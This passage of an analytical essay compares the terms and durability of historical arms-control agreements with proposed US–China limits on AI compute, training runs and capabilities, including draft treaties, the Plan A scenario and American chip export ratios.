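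Robert Powell, also in 1991, argued that a state minds a rival's larger gain because the rival might turn it into military strength and use it. If war would be so destructive that no one would start one, the larger gain does less harm. This helps to explain why the United States could accept fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972, when both could retaliate after any attack. It also suggests that states will resist unequal limits most strongly on weapons that could destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

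### Shifting power

Another obstacle, which Fearon and Powell both examined, is that a state growing stronger cannot easily make believable promises. Suppose state A could secure 60% of what is in dispute by acting now but only 30% in ten years, because state B is growing faster. B can promise to leave A with 60%, but A knows that in ten years B will have little reason to keep that promise. A may therefore prefer to race or fight while it is ahead.

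An arms limit can solve this problem if a weapons buildup is causing the shift, because it stops the buildup. It can do little about economic growth, new alliances or technologies it does not cover. Albertson compares an agreement to a levee because it diverts competition from one dangerous point but may strengthen it elsewhere, and because it needs constant repair.

Rising states do not always press their advantage. *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security* (2018) argues that China has many neighbours and therefore has reason to avoid preying on the United States, and perhaps to cooperate with it in the long term. It also cites China's restraint in nuclear weapons. China then had about 280 warheads and has more than doubled that number since, so this part of the case is now much weaker, though the argument from geography does not depend on it.

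### The danger of being inspected

Powell showed in 1993 that the cost of arming, and the shift in power it brings, can lead rivals into an arms race or a war. Debs and Monteiro added in 2014 that this happens only when a state can arm in secret. Coe and Vaynman ask why a state that wants a deal doesn't let its rival inspect its arms.

In their model, A watches B, which could arm secretly. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ. A deal that relies only on A's own intelligence can hold if

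δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

S is what A and B save by avoiding a race, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. W is what B could expect once it had the new weapons, V is what B would get if the deal collapsed, and δ is how much both value the next period relative to this one. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

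Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10, and a race would leave A with 6 and B with 2, wasting the other 2. The new weapons would raise B's prospects from 2 to 7, an attempt uses up 0.1, and δ is 0.9. A then needs at least a 31% chance of detecting a failed attempt if one attempt in five succeeds, and at least a 91% chance if two in five succeed. Monitoring therefore has to be much better for a technology that lets a state break out quickly.

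B can improve A's chances of detecting cheating by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors usually learn other things too, and no deal is possible when the access A needs for reassurance would also endanger B. Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

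How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what it limits. Checking a ban on making uranium and plutonium for weapons would require visits to a few large plants that work slowly. Inspectors would have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. Technologies with both civilian and military uses pose a further difficulty, because governments don't want to limit the valuable civilian uses (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*).

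Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them. But he also lived in them, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors at such sites even after it had stopped the programmes.

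Between the world wars, navies could count each other's battleships through spies and newspapers, but checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty warned about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing the shortage might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

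In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and place, and then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At the Soviet missile factory where American inspectors were stationed, a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The evidence fits the theory well, but other things often changed at the same time as monitoring. Coe and Vaynman say satellites made the SALT freeze possible in 1972 after a similar proposal had failed in 1964, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had also taken the lead in launchers. The theory is also mainly about whether rivals can agree on any limit, and less about when one of them will accept a lower limit than the other.

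### Status and approval at home

A limit can be militarily tolerable and still humiliate the state that accepts it. The political scientist Steven Ward argued in 2017 that when a rising power's leaders believe others will never grant it equal standing, its nationalists can more easily discredit moderates who favour cooperation. One of his cases is Japan between 1922 and 1936. Governments can sometimes avoid the problem with careful wording. The SALT freeze stated no ratio, and the Iran deal called its limits voluntary. But wording would probably not have kept Japan in the naval treaties, since its navy also wanted ships that the treaties banned.

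In 1988 Robert Putnam described negotiation between governments as a game on two levels, in which each government bargains with the other and with its own legislature, ministries and interest groups. A government's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of deals it could get approved at home. The two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say, for example, that the Senate would reject anything more generous. But if both win-sets are small, there may be no deal that both sides can ratify.

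*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, criticises arms control supporters for assuming that any deal that could now win enough support in Washington would be unacceptable to other countries. They therefore stop developing alternatives, which helps people who oppose all limits.

The ABM Treaty shows how a government can enlarge its win-set, the range of agreements that can gain domestic approval. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the State Department and the arms control agency wanted to stop missile defences permanently because they thought the technology dangerous. Pentagon officials wanted to hold back Soviet defences while American engineers improved their own. The treaty restricted deployment at once but allowed research, some testing and withdrawal. Both camps could support it, though they hoped for opposite results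 in thirty years' time.

Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*.

### The cases compared

The table scores 17 negotiations on these conditions and on the four tests of success. Brackets mark the party whose acceptance of a lower limit, a larger cut or heavier duties was most in question. "No deal worse" means this party expected to lose by refusing. "Steady balance" means the limits covered any large shift in power then under way. "Safe checks" means the parties could monitor the limits without serious danger to themselves. The table omits tolerance for relative loss because nobody can observe it separately from the decision to accept.

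| Negotiation | No deal worse | Compensation | Steady balance | Safe checks | Rank accepted | Support at home | Signed | Obeyed | Changed forces | Years in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 (Germany) | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 15 |
| Washington, 1922 (Japan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 13 |
| Geneva, 1927 (Britain) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | – | – |
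| London, 1930 (Japan) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 6 |
| Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 (France) | No | No | No | No | No | – | No | – | – | – |
| Anglo-German, 1935 (Britain) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | 4 |
| Cuba and Turkey, 1962 (Soviet Union) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Single exchange |
| NPT, 1968 (non-nuclear states) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably | 56 so far |
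| SALT freeze, 1972 (United States) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably | 14 |
| MBFR, 1973–89 (Soviet Union) | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | – | No | – | – | – |
| SALT II, 1979 (Soviet Union) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Little | 7 |
| INF talks, 1981–83 (Soviet Union) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | No | – | – | – |
| Reykjavik, 1986 (United States) | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | – | No | – | – | – |
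| INF Treaty, 1987 (Soviet Union) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 31 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 (developing countries) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 37 so far |
| CFE, 1990 (Soviet Union) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 15 |
| Iran deal, 2015 (Iran) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3 |

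The party in question expected to lose by refusing, at least in part, in all 12 deals and in none of the five failures. This is close to the definition of the basic test, so it proves little. The difference in monitoring is more informative. Safe checks were fully available in 11 of the 12 deals but in only one of the five failures, Geneva. Compensation was also more common in the deals (eight of 12) than in the failures (one of five).

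In three pairs of negotiations, similar parties failed and later succeeded on much the same subject, which allows a closer comparison. Britain refused to reduce its cruiser requirement in 1927, but did so after the US Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers. The Soviet Union rejected the zero option in 1981 and accepted a broader version after American missiles had arrived. The MBFR talks failed, but the later CFE talks succeeded even though NATO still had fewer tanks. Pressure increased clearly in the first two pairs and less clearly in the third. In all three, at least one side also had a new leader before the talks succeeded, as Vaynman's argument would predict.

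Domestic support is the factor most closely associated with how long the agreements lasted. Excluding the single exchange over Cuba, the seven agreements with solid support have been in effect for a median of 15 years so far, compared with six and a half years for the four without it. The Anglo-German agreement is a clear exception, because it had strong support in Britain but lasted only four years.

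### Lippert's comparison of 22 agreements

In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert looks for combinations of conditions associated with success instead of testing each condition alone. Lippert scores the success of 22 agreements from 0 to 1, based on how long each lasted, whether it is still in use, and whether and why the parties went to war. Thirteen scored 1, four scored 0 and five fell in between.

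Lippert considered four conditions: rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's forces as a whole, a demilitarised area, and delegation, which means giving an outside body, such as the United Nations, authority to monitor or enforce the agreement.

Three combinations of conditions contained only successes. In one, great powers demilitarised a limited area without an outside body, as they did in the Spitsbergen and Åland islands in the early 1920s. The other two involved an outside body and no great-power rivalry, as in Cyprus and the Balkans. Together the three combinations covered only about half of the success in the data.

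The agreements that most resemble an arms limit between today's rivals did badly on Lippert's scores. Four agreements set national limits between great-power rivals without a demilitarised area or an outside body. The London naval treaties and the Anglo-German agreement scored 0, CFE 0.4 and INF 0.6. The eight agreements that combined great-power rivalry with national limits, including these four, average 0.48, while the seven with rivalry but no national limits average 0.86. Only two of the eight got full marks, the settlements after the Second World War and the German settlement of 1990, and neither was a balance between active rivals.

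The scoring favours agreements that required little. The ban on fortifying Spitsbergen scored 1, but hardly anyone wanted to fortify it. The INF Treaty scored 0.6, although it eliminated 2,692 missiles and lasted 31 years. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia also scored 1, even though Russia kept troops in two Georgian regions. The four conditions also do not always separate success from failure, since the Kosovo and Georgia agreements had the same combination as the Minsk agreements on Ukraine, which scored 0.

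Lippert suggests that delegation to an outside body may help when great powers are involved. None of the peacetime limits between great-power rivals involved much delegation, so the data can't show whether such a body would have saved the INF or CFE treaties.

### Whether politics has to improve first

The strategist Colin Gray thought that most of this analysis has the wrong starting point. He argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the political hostility that makes rivals arm also prevents them from agreeing on meaningful limits, and that once the hostility ends, they no longer need the limits. The researcher Sibylle Bauer summarises this "arms control paradox" as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible.

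Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, came to a similar view of the Soviet case, saying that the political relationship had driven arms control "much more than the other way around" (Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). The timing of the largest cuts in Europe supports this, since the CFE Treaty came as the Cold War was ending.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) extends the argument to the present, holding that the United States keeps to treaties while its adversaries ignore them when convenient, and that American restraint does not lead to theirs. As evidence, Dodge cites the growth of Soviet warheads after 1972 and the further cuts that the United States and Russia agreed on in 2002, as the ABM Treaty was ending. Both examples count against the idea that limiting defences is enough to limit missiles. But Dodge wrongly says that the ABM Treaty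 prohibited American research on missile defence. The officials who wanted a future advantage had made sure that research could continue.

Egel and Vaynman reply that states have signed agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad, and give the INF Treaty as an example from a tense period. But relations were already improving by December 1987, when that treaty was signed, so SALT is a better example. Nixon went to Moscow to sign it in May 1972, two weeks after ordering the mining of the main harbour of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Gray could answer that the SALT freeze was unimportant because it did not limit the number of warheads.

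The Iran deal is harder for Gray to explain. Iran and the United States had no diplomatic relations, yet Iran accepted deep limits and kept to them. Continued hostility did help end the deal within three years. Gray's argument therefore explains why agreements between enemies break down better than it predicts whether enemies can sign them.

### Limits as a way to compete

Maurer argues that rivals can use arms control as part of their competition, so they can reach agreements even if their political relations don't improve. Officials may use a treaty to gain time, or to shift the competition to where their own country is stronger, such as from land to sea or from the number of weapons to their quality. In this view, a treaty that pushes rivals into other weapons may be doing what one of them intended.

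The Pentagon's last proposal in the ABM talks was an extreme attempt to gain an advantage. It would have let the United States place short-range interceptors beside each of its missile silos, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected it because they thought the Soviets would accept only equal limits. The pursuit of advantage therefore had little effect on the number of sites the treaty allowed, but it had more effect on what the treaty left unrestricted.

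Two competing governments can still agree on limits if each expects to gain from the competition the treaty still allows. Such a deal is likely to come under strain once events show which of them was right. This helps explain why treaties contain odd gaps and why governments later lose interest in the treaties. The explanation is hard to test because almost any treaty will turn out to have helped someone, so historians need records of what officials intended beforehand. Maurer acknowledges that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

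### How long equal and unequal limits lasted

Equal limits between military rivals have lasted somewhat longer than unequal ones. SALT II was in effect for seven years; START I, New START and CFE for 15 each; the ABM Treaty for 30; and INF for 31. Their median is 15 years. Among unequal limits, the Iran deal lasted three years, the Anglo-German agreement four, the London treaty six, the Washington treaty 13, the SALT freeze 14 and Versailles 15. Their median is 9.5 years, or 13.5 if the NPT and Germany's 1990 limits, both still in force, are included.

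The difference is too small, and depends too much on the choice of cases, to be strong evidence. Three of the six unequal agreements ended in the late 1930s as Japan and Germany prepared for war, when equal limits would probably not have survived either. The SALT freeze seems to have lasted twice as long as SALT II, but only because it began earlier; the United States abandoned both at the same time in 1986.

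Historians also know most about negotiations that produced a treaty or a famous failure. The record leaves out proposals that governments dismissed in private and most of the tacit restraint that Schelling thought so important. Still, Japan in 1922 and the United States in 1972 show that a great power will sometimes accept a lower limit than its rival without having lost a war. But the known cases are too few, and too closely connected, to show how likely another pair of rivals would be to do the same.

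The limits differ more clearly in why they ended than in how long they lasted. Most of the unequal limits ended because the party allowed less wanted more and thought it could get it, as Japan did once and Germany twice. The Iran deal instead broke down when the United States stopped providing the compensation.

Equal limits more often came under pressure from countries or weapons they did not cover. The United States left the ABM Treaty partly to defend itself against smaller states. China's missiles made both the INF Treaty and New START less attractive to the United States, although its official reason for leaving INF was alleged Russian violations. CFE kept its two equal ceilings after one of the two alliances had disappeared. Albertson therefore recommends judging a proposed agreement by its breadth, durability, complexity and cost, as well as the depth of its cuts.

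## Unequal limits on computing power for AI

The agreements compared so far mostly limited things that governments could count, such as launchers, tanks or kilograms of uranium. Proposals for limiting AI usually involve limits on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. According to United Nations (2025), an advisory brief on verification, compute is suitable to limit because inspectors can measure it and only a small number of companies have much of it. No treaty limits compute yet, but researchers have drafted detailed terms, and the United States has used a ratio in its rules on selling chips to China.

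### What a limit could count

The narrowest limit would apply to a single training run, the process that produces an AI model. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Under a limit on runs, a country could still own any number of chips and use them for smaller runs or other work, such as serving customers.

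A limit on the national stock would cap a country's total AI chips, much as the Washington treaty capped battleship tonnage. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million in January 2026. A stock limit covers both training and everyday use, but a country could still use its whole allowance on one enormous model.

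Governments could instead limit chip production. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments would have fewer places to watch. But chips last for several years, so a cap on new ones would leave today's unequal stocks in place for most of that time.

Finally, governments could limit the growth of computing power, for instance to one doubling a year. This suits a technology that is expanding fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Like a proportional cut, a growth limit needs an agreed starting count.

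### How far ahead the United States is

Most recent estimates give the United States between seven and twelve times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offers a database, last updated on 12 November 2026, that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch's estimate that the United States received about 72% of the compute supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts total US compute at 9 to 12 times China's.

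Other measures give different results. An older estimate from Epoch AI covers only clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. At the other extreme, *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that assumes a 16-fold American advantage in training compute.

| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
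| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute supplied, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | Under 10% | Over 7 to 1 |
| National stocks, April 2026 | – | – | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
| Training compute, 2026 | – | – | About 16 to 1 |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. In the newsletter's yearly figures, however, the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

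Counting chips instead of compute would help the United States in a negotiation. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of compute, because its average chip was at most about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. A treaty that set each country's limit in number of chips would therefore make China look better supplied than it is.

A tenfold lead in compute produces AI that is less than ten times better. In the analysis that Heffernan cites, a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself put American models about 13 months ahead. The estimated lead is about half that, because Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones.

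The arithmetic below uses 12 million H100 equivalents for the United States and 1.2 million for China, which are reasonable round figures for the start of 2026. The ratio is 10 to 1, and the figures are consistent with a world total of 15 million.

### Ten units against one

Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1. The rules that earlier negotiators argued over would have these effects:

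| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, today | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Equal cut of 1 | 9 | 0 | – | 9 |
| Proportional cut of half | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Common ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio of 5:3, leader frozen | 10 | Up to 6 | 1.67 | 4 |
| One doubling for both, after a year | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |

The common ceiling requires the leader to give up 90% of its compute and the follower none. By comparison, the CFE Treaty's common ceilings required the Eastern countries to give up about 31% of their declared weapons. Halving both sides' compute could leave the follower with too little to train a leading model.

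If the leader has 10 units of computing power and the follower has 1, the 5:3 ratio that held Japan back in 1922 would let the follower grow sixfold while the leader stayed at 10. Letting both double their computing power once a year would keep the ratio at 10:1 but widen the gap from 9 units to 18 in the first year.

These losses look different when compared with what each side expects to have without a deal. If both stocks would otherwise triple every year, as the world's did in 2025, halving the leader's stock only returns it to its level of about eight months earlier. The common ceiling of 1 sets it back a little over two years. A freeze at 10 requires no cut, but after one year the leader has 20 units fewer than it would have had. Meanwhile, a follower that kept tripling would reach its limit of 6 in about 20 months.

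A limit could also narrow the ratio without any cuts, by letting the follower grow faster. If the leader doubled its compute each year and the follower tripled its own, they would have 160 and 81 units after four years, a ratio just under 2 to 1. The gap would grow from 9 units to 79 over those four years and start to shrink only in the fifth.

Whether the ratio or the gap matters more depends on what the compute can do. If it runs AI workers, each extra unit helps, and a large gap gives the leader a large advantage. But if 5 units are enough to train a system that could decide a conflict, the follower's growth from 1 unit to 6 matters far more than any units the leader adds above 5.

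### The same training limit for every country

Some researchers propose a common limit on training because they are concerned about such a system. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods.

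The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, from the US company OpenAI, used about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies in both countries have therefore already trained models that exceed the proposed limit.

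Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the speed given earlier, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. So the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could evade the approval rule fairly easily, but the ban would be much harder to evade.

This limit is formally the same for both countries, but the United States would give up more. If every chip in China could work on one run, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 minutes, while all the American chips would take less than two. Both countries have far more compute than the largest permitted run needs, so the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train a bigger model than China's. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They also estimate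 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which suggests that they see the lead as fairly small.

Some inequality would remain. The draft lets countries keep their existing chips and use them to run current models. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of a permitted model, for business or for its armed forces. The United States and China would also initially be the only members of the council governing the treaty. Other countries would have to follow the same training limits but would have less say in changing them, so the treaty would have two classes of member, as the NPT does.

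The remaining chips also make breakout easier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could abandon the deal and quickly start a dangerous training run, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They accept this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI. But the risk isn't equal, because once the deal collapsed, the country with more chips could train faster, and China would no longer have the same limit as the United States.

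Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to check from the chip itself whether it was training a model. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

### Unequal growth in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, would let compute keep growing under joint control. AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down at the end of the 2020s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

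First, the two governments would account for each other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that they would jointly control the supply of new chips, use sales records and other evidence to find existing ones, and move nearly all of those to sites the other country could audit. The scenario's planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

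If China and the United States each hid the same percentage of their chips, the United States would hide more. Using the round figures for early 2026, 1.5% is 18,000 H100 equivalents for China and 180,000 for the United States. As with missiles, the weaker party has more to fear from the same percentage error, unless it is also better at hiding chips.

The two countries would then build much more compute, but at different rates. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by a research group that broadly supports the plan, gives the shares that the scenario assumes:

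| | United States | China | Other countries | United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |

The world's compute would grow about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and no more than twofold a year after that, reaching roughly 10,000 times its starting level by 2040. With these shares, American compute would grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute about 25,000-fold. The final ratio is close to the 5:3 of 1922, although no country would have reduced its total. These figures are outcomes in a scenario, not ceilings that a treaty would assign to each country.

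Plan A would use tradable permits to hold growth to about one doubling a year. In such a system, regulators decide how much new compute the world may add, issue permits for that amount, and let the holders sell them. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, and regulators issue permits for 11 more. If the permits are divided in proportion to existing stocks, the leader ends up with 20 units and the follower with 2. If they are divided equally, the two end up with 15.5 and 6.5, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The follower might then sell 2 units' worth of permits to the leader, leaving them with 17.5 and 4.5.

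Most of the dispute over ratios would therefore shift to who gets the initial permits. Trading would let a leader pay for part of its lead, a more flexible form of compensation than any earlier treaty offered. But it might work badly between rivals because, unlike a power company selling a pollution permit, a country selling a computing permit would have to worry that the buyer would use it to defeat the seller in a war.

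The two countries would also pause AI development together in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached roughly the level of the best human experts. To discourage cheating, each would be able to disable the other's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival government. If one country cheated, the other could withhold permission or destroy the data centres. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

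Each country could keep up to as much compute as it had before the deal in storage, safe from destruction. If both then destroyed the rest, the balance would return from 1.75 to 1 to the original 10 to 1. China would therefore lose its relative gains if the deal collapsed, which would give it a reason to keep its promises as it grew. This reassures the United States only if the threat of destruction is believable, and Forethought doubts that either government would destroy so much of its own economy along with its rival's.

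### Ratios in American export rules

The United States has meanwhile limited China's compute without negotiating. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In January 2025 it proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to the middle tier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that American cloud companies would also have had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. President Trump rescinded the framework, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

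Trump then allowed sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip about a generation behind the company's best. Under a January 2026 rule, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. This 2-to-1 ratio applied only to sales of that chip. China's allowance would rise whenever American customers bought more, much as the German navy's limit in 1935 was tied to the size of Britain's fleet.

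AI Frontiers argues that this is too generous because the rule might permit sales of 2 million H200s, each of which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. Suppose that, without these sales, the United States and China would each double their early 2026 stocks within a year, to 24 million and 2.4 million H100 equivalents. The sales would raise China's stock to 4.4 million and cut the American lead from 10 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1.

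The article suggests aiming for a lead in total compute of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. In the same example, a target of 8 to 1 would allow sales of 600,000 H200s, and 9 to 1 would allow about 270,000. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to approve sales only while the lead is at least 10 to 1, which would allow none. The proposed ratios fall within a fairly narrow range, but small changes within it would allow or block the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips.

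Nobody knows China's total well enough to apply such a rule precisely. Moolenaar's threshold falls within the estimated range of 9 to 12. For 2025, the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If these were all Huawei's 910C, the difference would equal about 450,000 H100s, more than a third of the round figure for China's whole stock. Analysts also have to guess how many chips smugglers bring in and how soon old ones wear out. Moolenaar has suggested a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies, but AI Frontiers objects that one bad estimate could cause a year's worth of orders to be wrongly approved or blocked.

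The 2 to 1 limit may not have mattered much. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over 2 million H200s, but their government wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had largely conceded the Chinese market.

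The United States tightened its rules again in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* reports new restrictions on the most advanced Nvidia chips, including on Chinese companies' remote use of them through data centres in South-east Asia. The United States could act quickly because it had promised China nothing. But China hasn't promised anything either, so it is free to make as many of its own chips as its factories can produce.

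### Chips compared with ships and missiles

After the Washington conference, the United States, Britain and Japan had 50 capital ships between them, which could be tracked individually. AI chips are harder to track, because there are millions of them and each one fits in a suitcase. But leading developers need thousands of chips together, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, which makes the chips easier to find. A few dozen hidden chips would hardly matter under a national limit of millions, though they would break the draft treaty's 16-chip rule.

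Chips also vary more than ships of the same class. Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents by comparing chips' maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but notes that different chips have different strengths. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, which determines how fast it can move data. So 100,000 H200s equal about 132,000 of Huawei's chips by processing power, but 150,000 by memory bandwidth. Negotiators would probably argue over which measure to use, as Britain and the United States argued over cruisers, because each country would want one that made its own chips count for less. Manufacturers would also design around the rules. Nvidia has already made chips for China that stay just below American export thresholds, much as navies built cruisers to the exact limits of the Washington treaty.

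Any count of a country's chips would go out of date quickly. The battleship numbers agreed in 1922 were still meaningful ten years later, but if a country's stock of chips triples every year, a six-month-old count misses about 42% of the current stock.

Companies own most of the chips that governments would be limiting. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because they belonged to the navy and had no civilian use. An American president who agreed to a deep cut in compute would have to take working equipment from some of the world's richest companies, and their customers would lose services they relied on. Limits on growth are therefore much easier to imagine than cuts.

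A country can also use chips located abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, plans its biggest foreign data centre in Brazil. A limit based on location would count those chips as Brazilian, one based on ownership would count them as Chinese, and one based on use would count them as American if an American company rented them. Missiles in Turkey raised a similar question in 1962, although they could not be rented out.

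Negotiators would have to decide which devices count as AI chips, since phones and home computers can do the same arithmetic. Plan A's planners estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the computers in the world, and no government could gather that many secretly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A treaty could therefore leave out consumer devices for now. If production of these devices roughly doubled, the planners would consider requiring permits for them too, or redesigning them to be useless for training.

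Chip production is easier to control than the production of ships or missiles. The great powers of the 1920s had their own shipyards, but only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and most of the best ones are in Taiwan or other places friendly to the United States. China's main manufacturer, SMIC, has much lower yields. In September 2026 CNAS estimated that only 26% of SMIC's chips at one advanced level were usable, against 90% for the Taiwanese company TSMC, according to Heffernan. China's disadvantage in production gives the United States a means of enforcement that it never had over Soviet missiles, but it also gives China a reason to build independent factories before accepting any limit.

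After inspectors find the chips, they still have to determine what the chips are being used for. A missile silo has only one use, but the same computing cluster can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but they can't reliably distinguish between these uses. Engineers have proposed taps on the cables between chips and sensors that record changes in power use. These devices would have to show whether a banned training run was under way without giving a rival the customers' data or the model itself.

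## Limits on AI capability and different duties for leaders and followers

A government could count a rival's chips perfectly and still not know what the rival's AI systems could do, so some people would limit the abilities of the systems themselves. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, Governor Gavin Newsom of California described a choice in 2024 between counting the computations behind a model and judging "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

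Under a capability cap, a company could keep all its chips and use them for drug research or customer service, provided that none of its models could, for example, guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The cap would also apply to a small, cheap model with a dangerous ability, which a limit on training compute would not cover.

Many proposals set conditions on an AI capability instead of banning it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y, and must delay the model if they are not ready. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on how soon X will arrive, because someone who thinks it is decades away expects the rule to impose little burden until then. That could help two governments with very different forecasts agree on a rule.

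### Why a common cap binds the leader first

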